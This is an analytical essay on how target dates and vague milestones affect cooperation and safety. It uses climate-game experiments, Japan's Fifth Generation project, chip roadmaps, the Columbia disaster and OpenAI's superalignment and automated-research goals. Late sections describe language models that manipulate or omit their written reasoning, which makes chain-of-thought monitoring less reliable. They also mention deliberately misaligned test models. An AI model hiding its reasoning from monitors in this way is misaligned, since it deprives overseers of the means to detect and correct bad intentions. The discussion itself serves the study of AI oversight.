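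The experiments on coordination come mostly from research on climate change. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues published a game about avoiding a shared loss, which *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* later described and repeated. Six people start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, each can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever money they have left. If it doesn't, they have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it, depending on the version.

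A player who gives a fair share of €20 keeps the other €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Contributing clearly benefits the group only when the risk is 90%, and even then about half of Milinski's groups missed the target.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied what happens when players, unlike those above, don't know where the threshold is. They put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to spend on poker chips, plus a separate €20 that students could partly lose but couldn't spend on chips. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid all ten players €0.05. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each player lost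 €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group total and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 chips and nine players have given 15 each, 135 in all. If the tenth player also gives 15, that costs €6 of the player's €11. The player keeps the other €5, receives €7.50 from the group's 150 chips, and ends with €12.50. If the tenth player gives nothing, the player keeps all €11 and receives €6.75 from the others' chips, but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold, and ends with €2.75. Contributing therefore leaves the tenth player €9.75 better off.

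Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Only a total of 200 is completely safe, so the other nine players give 20 each. If the tenth player does the same, that player spends all €11 and ends with the €10 that 200 chips pay. A player who buys only the ten cheap chips keeps €10 and receives €9.50. The group total is then 190, which leaves a 10% chance of losing €15, an average loss of €1.50. The player ends with €18 on average, €8 more than by contributing fully.

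Every player can work this out. If all ten buy only cheap chips, the total falls to 100, the loss is certain and each player ends with nothing. If they then stop buying even cheap chips, each ends €4 down. All the players would have been better off with a total of 200, but none could trust the others to buy enough chips to keep it there.

An expensive chip costs €1 and pays its buyer €0.05, so the net cost is €0.95. If the threshold could lie anywhere within a range of *R* chips, one more chip reduces the risk of losing €15 by 1/*R*, which is worth 15/*R* euros. Buying it is worthwhile only if the range of uncertainty, *R*, is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

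In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with three narrower ranges and another 300 students. They reused the 2012 results for the known threshold and the widest range, so the two papers are not fully independent. Each row of the table covers ten groups.

| Threshold | Benefit to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Chips needed to be safe | Average group total | Groups that avoided the loss |
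|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the 150th chip | 150 | 151 | 8 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 155 | 154 | 4 for certain, 6 with a 30–80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 160 | 117 | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 165 | 113 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 200 | 77 | 1 with a 7% chance |

Cooperation collapsed between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, which matched the calculation. Although people still gave more than purely self-interested players would, they never gave enough.

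Pledges also became less reliable. With a known threshold, 98% of players gave at least as much as they had pledged, compared with 18% for the widest range. Players facing the widest range pledged slightly more on average than those who knew the threshold (15.8 chips against 14.7) but gave about half as much as them. Someone who saw only the pledges would have thought the uncertain groups were taking the danger more seriously.

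Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. When the threshold was fixed but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the loss. Milinski's groups, by contrast, did worse when the loss was less likely. Players may therefore be able to cooperate even if they disagree about exactly how bad a disaster would be, as long as they all expect it to be bad enough.

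The sharp collapse may not be universal. Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge that in earlier experiments, people contributed less only when the range became much wider, while moderate increases had no significant effect. Those experiments usually had five players, no communication and participants who played every version. The dividing line of 15.8 chips also depends on this game's prices. Each group played for real money only once, whereas AI companies make decisions repeatedly and can respond when a rival breaks its word.

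### What this implies for vague AI milestones

AI companies face a similar problem if a catastrophe would hurt all of them and each can help prevent it by giving up speed and money for safety. Nobody knows what level of capability would be too dangerous, so the companies resemble the groups with a wide range. The experiments suggest that the companies would make generous voluntary promises and often break them.

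In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, the amount of uncertainty that players can tolerate grows in proportion to what they stand to lose. If the loss had been at least €95 instead of €15, full contributions would have been an equilibrium even for the widest range, although contributing nothing would also have been one. A company that expected a global catastrophe to harm it too might therefore hold back without knowing exactly where the danger began. But it would have to believe that its own progress made the catastrophe more likely, and companies disagree about that.

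Defining a milestone more precisely does not by itself solve the problem. In 2009, the Copenhagen Accord named a clear limit of 2°C of warming, but nobody knew whether disaster would begin there, and countries pledged too little to stay below it. A company could likewise pass a precisely worded AI milestone and find that nothing bad happened.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend attaching a penalty that people control. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so those countries faced a definite loss whatever the state of the atmosphere. An AI milestone could work the same way if companies lost something valuable by crossing it without agreed safeguards, and its wording would then matter a great deal.

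Suppose a company could make its next model up to five steps more capable. Each step is worth $1 billion, and crossing the threshold without authorisation costs $10 billion. If the wording is precise enough that the threshold must fall somewhere within those five steps, each step adds a 20% chance of the penalty, which costs $2 billion on average, so the company should stay where it is. If the wording is so vague that the threshold could fall anywhere within the next 20 steps, each step adds only a 5% chance, which costs $0.5 billion on average, so the company does best by taking all five steps, even though the penalty is the same.

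## What earlier programmes with target dates show

Three earlier programmes provide evidence on different possible effects of a target date. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project provides evidence on whether a target provokes rivals, the semiconductor roadmaps on whether shared targets can coordinate an industry, and NASA's date for completing part of the International Space Station on whether a deadline weakens safety.

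### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In April 1982 the Japanese government and several computer makers set up a research institute, ICOT, to build a new kind of computer that would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. According to Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer*, the planners wanted a prototype that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second, at a time when a typical workstation managed about 100,000. They allowed three years for early research, four for building the subsystems and three for a working prototype.

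The project took eleven years instead of ten, ending in March 1993. By then, ICOT had built machines with 256 and 512 processors. A theorem-proving program ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one, about 86% of the ideal speed-up. ICOT believes it achieved its initial goal. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the gains from parallel processing and the use of logic to design both machines and software. But ICOT then spent two years adapting its software to ordinary Unix computers so other researchers could use it, which suggests it did not expect its special hardware to spread.

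Other countries responded long before any of these results existed. *Project START* lists the MCC research consortium in the United States, ESPRIT in Europe and the Alvey programme in Britain as responses to the Japanese challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, also started the Strategic Computing programme and spent an extra $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993.

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, describes how that programme began. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's main computing office, believed that microelectronics, computer architecture and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and he wanted much more money for them. His suggestion reached DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its plan. Cooper came to believe that the Japanese project was no major threat,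 but it gave him "a potent political lever" for raising money. In his written proposal, Kahn asked for roughly $650–730 million over six years and cited competition with Japan as the justification, warning that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on one class of AI technology.

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost of the whole Japanese project at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. DARPA's extra spending alone was about 2.4 times as much. The comparison is rough because the two programmes covered different work, but the American response was out of proportion to Japan's spending.

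A target can therefore prompt a rival to respond even if the rival's leaders doubt that the target matters, as long as someone there is already looking for money. Levin and Maas worried that a government would start a crash programme because it believed that one could succeed, but Cooper did not need to believe that Japan would succeed.

Some of the American spending would probably have happened anyway. The Defense Department had started a $320 million programme on military computer chips in 1979, and the Reagan administration was rapidly increasing defence spending when Kahn made his suggestion. The link to Japan is easier to trace for MCC. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, was alarmed to learn of the Japanese plan and wrote to the heads of computer companies. Partly because of his warning, the chairman of Control Data Corporation called 18 industry leaders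 to a meeting in Florida early in 1982, where they formed the consortium. Its members invested $300 million over eight years.

Strategic Computing never achieved the machine intelligence it promised, but it produced some remarkable advances, and its leaders continued the more successful parts under the name "high performance computing". The race wasted some money, as patent races do, but Roland and Shiman's account describes no skipped safety tests or anything similar. The case is good evidence that a target can draw new competitors into a race, but it is very poor evidence on whether they then become careless.

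The Japanese target was public and government-backed. Rival countries considered the field vital to their security and economies, and they had researchers with plans ready. Most of this is also true of AI today, although companies rather than governments have set the best-known targets. But Cooper found American computer companies reluctant to join in, whereas today's frontier developers are already racing. A new announcement probably changes their behaviour less than one would have in 1981, and may have more effect on governments that have not yet committed themselves.

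ICOT could move its dates, but this made little difference because the American programmes had been running for most of a decade by the time it took an extra year. An AI company that announces a date and later postpones it should not expect its rivals to slow down as well.

### The semiconductor roadmaps

To produce smaller transistors, a chipmaker needs other companies to supply lithography machines (which print circuit patterns onto silicon), purer materials and better testing equipment, some of which take years to develop. A toolmaker has no customers if it finishes too early and may lose them to a competitor if it finishes too late. If all the companies work towards the same dates, each can invest with more confidence that the others will be ready.

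In 1992 about 200 people from American companies, universities and government agencies met in Texas to agree on such dates. Gordon Moore, then chairman of the chipmaker Intel, was the general chair. Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe how eleven working groups drafted requirements for lithography, materials, packaging and other parts of the process, then alternated between joint and separate sessions until they reached a consensus. They covered the next 15 years. These are some of the targets:

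| | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature (thousandths of a millimetre) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Memory per chip | 16 megabits | 64 megabits | 256 megabits | 1 gigabit | 4 gigabits | 16 gigabits |
| Processing cost per square centimetre | $4.00 | $3.90 | $3.80 | $3.70 | $3.60 | $3.50 |

The groups also divided up the processing cost, with 35% going to lithography. A lithography company could then work out that its machines for 2001 would have to print 0.18-micrometre features for about $1.30 per square centimetre. Companies that made materials or testing equipment could plan for the same generation of chips.

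After comparing the groups' plans, the participants also concluded that design, testing and packaging were getting too little investment relative to manufacturing. SEMATECH, a research consortium of government and industry, started new work on these areas the following year. It later adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan, and the US government used the roadmap to help set research priorities.

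### Did the roadmaps fulfil themselves?

Moore's law, on which the roadmaps were based, began as Moore's 1965 prediction about how fast the number of components on a chip would grow. In 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) and the Computer History Museum both describe the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. If every company expects its suppliers and rivals to keep to the schedule, each has a strong reason to invest enough to keep to it too.

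The 1994 roadmap gives some support to this view. Its organisers assumed that complexity would keep growing fourfold every three years until 2010. Many experts doubted this, but nobody could agree on how much slower the growth would be, so the organisers kept the old rate. (Fourfold every three years is also faster than Moore's 1975 prediction. Over 15 years it gives growth of about 1,000-fold, compared with about 180-fold for a doubling every two years. Moore, in *Understanding Moores Law*, notes that people came to use his name for almost any exponential trend in technology.)

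Bits&Chips presents the opposite view, that costs fall along a *learning curve* as manufacturers gain experience, whatever their targets. The industry's productivity had already been growing by 25–30% a year for nearly three decades, so the roadmaps did not start the trend. The 1992 participants based their targets for feature size and complexity on past progress, so the industry would meet them if the trend simply continued. The National Research Council's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009) finds that chips improved faster in the late 1990s, soon after the first roadmaps. That timing is consistent with the roadmaps having helped, but it cannot separate their effect from that of other changes in those years.

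In an earlier attempt to beat the trend, a 1991 workshop run by a government advisory committee set out a plan to have a 1-gigabit memory chip of a faster type in early production by 2000, about one generation ahead of forecasts. People in the industry generally thought they could speed up the technology but questioned whether doing so was worth the cost. The roadmap they agreed on a year later scheduled the same chip for 2004. The companies were willing to coordinate on a date they already found commercially sensible, which is a much weaker effect than making them go faster than they wanted.

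According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, the roadmap became international in 1998, when the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined, and ended in 2016. *Looking to the Future* reports that the roadmap's organisers planned a broader one for devices and systems because people were using semiconductors in different ways. Press coverage of the final edition focused on the end of Moore's law and on ways to improve chips other than shrinking them. Earlier editions had also missed important changes, such as chipmakers moving memory controllers onto the main processor. A single set of dates is most useful when everyone agrees on the direction of progress, and by 2016 there was no longer a single direction.

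### Could AI developers copy the roadmaps?

The companies that had to meet the roadmap's targets helped to set them and revised them after two years. Nobody had the authority to stop a company that ignored the roadmap, but nobody needed it. A company that missed a date would lose sales, but the delay was not dangerous.

AI development has some of these features. Developers depend on chip suppliers and outside testers, who could prepare better if they knew what was coming. But a shared roadmap for AI capabilities would probably speed up development, as the chip roadmap was meant to do. A roadmap for safety is more promising. It could specify, for example, what kinds of deception a test must be able to detect before AI runs research projects alone, and who should build the test. The chip roadmaps had a working group on environment, safety and health, so one plan can cover both safety and technical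 requirements.

Chipmakers expected to profit from meeting their targets, whereas a safety test may earn its developer nothing and could delay a product while a rival releases one. Chipmakers could also check whether they had met a target by measuring a chip, but AI thresholds are much easier to dispute. A safety roadmap would therefore need someone to pay for the work and someone to judge the results, which chipmakers did not have to arrange for their main targets.

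### NASA's line in the sand

On 1 February 2003 the Space Shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. During its launch 16 days earlier, insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) examines NASA's management as well as the foam, including the agency's commitment to launch Node 2 on 19 February 2004. Node 2 was the section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station.

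The date came out of a planning exercise in 2001, after a task force recommended saving money by flying the Shuttle to the station no more than four times a year. It was realistic at the time, and managers assumed they could move it if they had good reason. But the station was late and over budget, and NASA had to prove to the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule. If NASA missed the date, it risked losing support for later parts of the station.

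NASA's leaders made sure everyone knew the target date for Node 2, 19 February 2004. Slides about its schedule margin typically took up more than half of the monthly briefings for the agency's head. Headquarters also sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Employees found the screen saver funny because they did not think NASA could meet the date, but they still understood what their leaders wanted.

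By the late summer of 2002, delays had left NASA with ten flights to prepare and launch in under 16 months. Station flights had to go in a fixed order, so one late flight could delay all the others. Managers planned work over the holidays, added a third shift and cut back some tests. In December they estimated that Node 2 would most probably launch between 19 March and 19 April 2004, but the slide showing this estimate kept 19 February as the target.

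### What happened to the foam warnings

Foam from the same part of the tank had hit one of the boosters during a flight in October 2002. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the foam loss as an "In-Flight Anomaly", as the agency had done with every other known loss from that spot. The managers chose a weaker category. They told the tank engineers to find the cause by 5 December, even though they planned to launch the next Shuttle on 10 November. They later postponed the deadline until after *Columbia*'s flight. Because of the weaker category, NASA's rules did not require managers to discuss the problem before launching *Columbia*, and the documents from its readiness review do not mention it.

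The safety office at headquarters provided little help. It estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area on the next flight, although NASA had not fixed anything. The Board later found that foam had come off that area on about 10% of all missions.

After the foam hit *Columbia*, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, mostly asked what it would mean for the next flight. She wrote that the earlier reason for continuing to fly "was lousy then and still is". Some engineers wanted to get pictures of the damaged wing, from the ground or by other means, but managers declined to request them. The Board concluded that most of the programme's concern was about the threat to the schedule, not to the spacecraft.

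The Board was confident that the date created pressure and influenced many decisions before the launch. It was more cautious about the two foam strikes, writing that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled them. Its statement of organisational causes lists schedule pressure alongside years of tight budgets, poor communication and reliance on past success.

The caution is justified because NASA had known about foam coming off that part of the tank since 1983, and in 1992 it launched a Shuttle before resolving foam damage from the previous flight. Managers had therefore spent at least ten years getting used to treating foam damage as a repair job before the Node 2 date put any pressure on them. The deadline gave them another reason to keep doing so. Without it, they might have investigated the October strike properly or found some other reason to keep flying.

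### Who noticed the pressure, and who could stop the launch

*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the Board's chairman, Admiral Gehman, as saying that every NASA manager denied there was schedule pressure, while the workers reported a lot of it. The Board found that most of the evidence supported the workers. In a press conference transcribed by SpaceRef, one Board member acknowledged that it is hard to say where encouraging a workforce ends and pressuring it begins. An outsider who asks only an AI company's executives whether a target date affects safety could easily get the same reassuring answer that NASA's managers gave.

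At NASA, the people responsible for the schedule also controlled the safety decisions, and this was the decisive weakness. In 2002 a task force suggested that an independent safety office should hold one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch. NASA had no such office when *Columbia* made its last flight. The US Navy's submarine programme, by contrast, has a separate organisation that checks safety requirements, and project managers cannot relax them without its approval.

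The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered deadlines an important management tool, but recommended that NASA regularly check them against the available resources and the extra risk. Its *Report Synopsis* (2003) also calls for taking authority over technical requirements away from those who manage schedules and budgets. Knowing about the dangers of schedule pressure was apparently not enough to prevent it. *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* describes a newspaper's review of internal documents, which found that managers gave in to schedule pressure again while preparing the Shuttle's return to flight.

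An AI company is in much the same position if the people who promised a launch date also decide whether a worrying test result justifies a delay. The students in the anagram experiment had to lie to turn a near miss into a success, but the *Columbia* case suggests that experienced professionals can get a similar result by classifying a problem as less serious.

AI companies have some advantages. They can repeat many of their tests cheaply, and a delay of a few weeks doesn't leave a crew stuck on a space station. But if each model helps to build the next, one delay may push back a whole series, as happened with NASA's station flights. Each delay would then add to the pressure to classify problems as minor.

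### A deadline that NASA met

These cases are poor evidence of how often targets cause harm, because all three are well known for their results. People rarely write histories of targets that nobody noticed or investigate deadlines that passed safely. The Shuttle programme flew 87 missions between the *Challenger* accident in 1986 and *Columbia*'s last flight without losing another crew, although NASA was often trying to keep to a schedule.

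Apollo is a useful check because the same agency had a much more ambitious deadline. In 1961 President Kennedy called for a Moon landing before the end of the decade, when NASA had only 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight. Three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in January 1967, and the deadline may have contributed. Congress then created an outside safety panel and required NASA to set up separate safety offices. NASA kept the deadline, landed on the Moon in July 1969, and lost no astronauts on any of the later Apollo flights. (Apollo 13 came close to disaster, but that was in 1970, after NASA had met its target.)

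A fixed public date therefore does not reliably cause a disaster, even in a dangerous programme. Money may explain part of the difference between Apollo and the Shuttle. Kennedy asked Congress for immense resources for Apollo, while the Shuttle's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the *Columbia* accident. Two programmes are too few to prove this, and luck probably mattered too. If money does help, the richest AI companies should be better placed than NASA was in 2002 to get things money can buy, such as more computers to run a safety test. That advantage would not extend to things that take time, such as gaining six months of experience with how people use a new model.

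## Two dated targets at OpenAI: aligning superintelligence and automating research

OpenAI has announced two major research goals with target dates. In July 2023 it gave itself four years to work out how to keep superintelligence under control, and in October 2025 it set dates for automating AI research. It disbanded the team behind the safety goal after ten months, but says it reached the first stage of the automation goal on time. Since one company set both goals only 27 months apart, they are easier to compare with each other than NASA's deadlines and the chipmakers' roadmaps are.

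### Four years to align superintelligence

Developers rely on people to judge what an AI does and correct it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argues that this will fail once AI is much smarter than its supervisors, which OpenAI thought could happen within the decade. OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to solve "the core technical challenges" of aligning superintelligence by July 2027. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

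They did not plan to solve the whole problem themselves. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview recorded soon after the announcement, describes a plan to build a trustworthy AI that does alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest. If that AI were itself misaligned, nobody could rely on its results, so OpenAI set out three steps for aligning it:

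1. Train it with help from other AI systems, which would evaluate work that people find hard to judge. The team would also study how a model applies what it has learned to tasks nobody can check.
2. Search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and confirm that the team's methods catch the worst of them.

The team could have measured progress with deliberately misaligned models, because researchers would know which models were misaligned and could count how many their methods failed to detect. But OpenAI set no dates for the steps. It defined success only in a footnote, which said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. This prevented OpenAI from simply declaring success, but OpenAI did not specify who belonged to that community or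 how many of them had to agree.

### What 20% of the computing meant

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This was a share of the computing it had secured by July 2023, not of whatever it had later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said that nobody told the team how to calculate the amount. The source mentioned three possible readings, which the table expresses as percentages of the July 2023 total:

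| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

Under the most generous reading, the amount of computing is four times what it is under the others. A fixed amount also becomes a smaller share of the total as a company grows. If OpenAI's computing had doubled every year, a fixed amount starting at 5% of the total would have fallen to about 0.6% by the fourth year.

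It was also unclear who should get the computing power. Kahn's sources thought it belonged to the team, but OpenAI pledged it to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. Its share came from an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassesses every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused.

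These people spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike's public statement when he resigned supports their account: he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how the promise is read. If OpenAI had meant to provide most of the computing at the end, giving 1% in the first year would have been enough. The refusals are more informative, because the team had work ready and the people who controlled the chips preferred to use them for something else.

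Kahn's sources disagree about when the trouble began. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never went back to work. Five sources say the team's access to computing got worse after this, and sources told Kahn that the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. One source says the problems had been there from the start.

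In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Fortune (2024) names eight more researchers who had left by late August, including the co-founder John Schulman. The team's best-known result was a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, the same problem that Anthropic gave its agents in April 2026. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of computing power held back more ambitious work.

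Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development over theories about how to control future ones. This is a reasonable approach to safety research, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling future models and then refused its requests for chips.

### A research intern by September 2026

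OpenAI introduced its automation goal more modestly. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He warned that "we may totally fail at this goal", but thought the public should know about it.

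Reports of the livestream mention no benchmark, pass mark or outside judge. The nearest thing to a test came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted to prove that the intern could complete whole pieces of work and reliably propose follow-up experiments, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Five months later, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) gave a different description, based on how long the tasks would take a person.

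| Date | What the intern should be able to do |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Complete whole pieces of work and reliably propose follow-up experiments |
| March 2026 | Handle tasks that would take a person a few days |
| September 2026 | Carry out well-defined tasks with people directing it, some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for a few days |

The "few days" standard was in print six months earlier, so OpenAI did not invent it after seeing its results. But the September definition leaves out proposing follow-up experiments, which is a serious omission because deciding what to try next is a large part of what separates a researcher from a programmer.

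Altman described the two goals as the "core thrust of our research program". Heaven reports that OpenAI combined its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to build the automated researcher. Pachocki (2026) says in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on it, but did not make this a priority because automating AI and alignment research seemed more urgent.

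Pachocki's main reason was competition. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that greatly speeding up AI research may not be the right choice for researchers collectively. This closely resembles the situation in the race models.

### Do the figures fit the definition?

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern "according to our measurements". Gear Live (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. Pogorelec (2026) was less sceptical and treated the goal as met in the headline, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

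A few days of research is perhaps 24 hours of work. The longest tasks for which OpenAI's text gives an intervention rate would take a person four to eight hours, and people had to intervene at least once in over half of the *successful* ones. This makes long unsupervised tasks look unlikely. If the intern gets through half of all day-long tasks without help, and a three-day task is like three of these in a row, it would complete only about one three-day task in eight (½ × ½ × ½) without help, even before counting failures. The intervention rate is still consistent with the definition, which allows for human direction, and a real intern who needs help once a day can be very useful.

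The figure counts a short clarification the same as an intervention that rescues the agent from a hopeless approach. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate and presumably avoided those they expected agents to fail. But success rates generally rose between January and July, and the data stop before the announcement, so the agents of September were probably better than these figures suggest.

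OpenAI has probably met its definition, mainly because the definition requires so little. It includes no minimum success rate and no limit on human help. A system that completed one in ten three-day tasks, with a researcher correcting it every few hours, could arguably qualify.

The most widely reported figure, OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, has little to do with the definition. OpenAI seems to count how long agents run, in units of eight hours, so a researcher who left one agent running around the clock would use three agent-workdays a day, even if it produced nothing useful. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) instead describes the figure as three days of research output. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) also points out that the number can sound like several extra researchers.

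Spending is just as hard to interpret. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

OpenAI's evidence from its help desks is partly anecdotal but more convincing, because a fall in requests for help is harder to explain by agents running for longer. Several teams held sessions where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in a main support channel also declined.

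High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text and code that agents produced. That share may understate their role in planning, because a decision about what to study next can fit in a paragraph while the code for it takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says people still set the priorities and judge the results, so agents probably made few of the important decisions.

The definition of the automated researcher due in March 2028 may be changing too. In October 2025 Pachocki described a system that could take on large projects autonomously, with limited human supervision. OpenAI now describes one that works "under human supervision" to advance AI and alignment. The newer version might be safer because people would stay involved, but it is also easier to achieve. Unless OpenAI publishes a test before then, outsiders will be unable to tell whether it met the original goal or a weaker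 one.

### A date for the researcher but not for safety

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that it does not know how to reach full RSI safely and could not assume alignment would keep pace with capability. If Superalignment had met its deadline, OpenAI would have had a solution to aligning superintelligence in July 2027, eight months before it expected an automated AI researcher. The announcement gives no date for knowing how to use automated researchers safely all the way to full RSI.

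OpenAI hopes the automated researcher it plans for 2028 will help with alignment. The Superalignment team had a similar aim in 2023, but it planned to build an alignment researcher first and devote it to safety. The 2028 researcher is meant for AI research in general, so alignment work will have to compete with other research for its time.

Pachocki argues for combining the two kinds of work because advances in alignment have often come from research that also made models more capable. Training on human feedback, for example, was key to early AI assistants. On this view, a separate safety team with its own deadline might miss the most useful discoveries. But safety work can still fall behind when the research is shared, and his essay contains an example.

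OpenAI's main method for checking its most capable models is to read their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out as they work. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning in training, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. An automated researcher would work on long tasks with many other agents, where this monitoring is getting harder.

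Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI had restricted some training that summer after security incidents. But he also says the strongest reason to train smarter models quickly is to defend against dangerous AI.

Kahn calls this circular because the answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. That criticism is a little unfair, since OpenAI cannot stop others from building or misusing AI by stopping its own work. The bigger problem is that every frontier developer can make the same argument, and if they all did, none would slow down.

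### Google DeepMind's different answer

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October 2026 safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own research. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

Amdahl's law makes this compatible with OpenAI's figures. If writing code took a fifth of the time needed to improve a model, making the coding four times as fast would speed up the whole process by only about 18%. OpenAI could therefore use agents heavily without improving its models much faster.

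The finding of no acceleration is harder to reconcile with what Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said a few weeks later. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He may have meant only that AI helps scientists design, train and debug new models, which fits the finding that AI automates some of the work. The lab may also have sped up since it gathered the evidence for its report. Or the two statements may differ because a finding of no acceleration is reassuring in a safety report, while in an interview it helps to sound as if the lab is ahead.

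Outsiders can't easily choose between these explanations. *Gemini 4 Argon* has separate headings for independent testing of risks from weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but its assessment of AI R&D has no such heading.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence because METR does not work for the company. METR could also tell readers whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had redacted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers METR's estimate of a doubled pace consistent with OpenAI's statements about itself, but the agreement is only rough because OpenAI has published no estimate of its overall speed-up. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent more complex work. OpenAI's definition of an intern has the same limitation, because it covers only well-defined tasks.

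### Why one goal kept its resources

The clearest difference between the two goals is that automating research pays for itself, because OpenAI can sell better agents and use them to speed up its other research. Altman planned to run the automated researcher on hundreds of thousands of chips. The Superalignment team had to ask for computing that other teams could use to build products, and its goal offered OpenAI much less in return before July 2027. A written promise of 20% did not protect the team's computing, at least partly because nobody had agreed on what the 20% was or given the team a way to claim it.

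Superalignment had senior support, since Sutskever, who led it with Leike, was a co-founder and, at the time, chief scientist. But the two did not control the chips. If most of Kahn's sources are right, the team relied too heavily on Sutskever's influence and would have been safer with a fixed allocation that it did not have to defend every quarter. If the source who disagreed is right, his influence was not enough even while he had it. In both cases, the people responsible for the goal had to ask others for the chips they needed. The automation goal, by contrast, belonged to the chief executive and the chief scientist, and most of the research organisation was working towards it.

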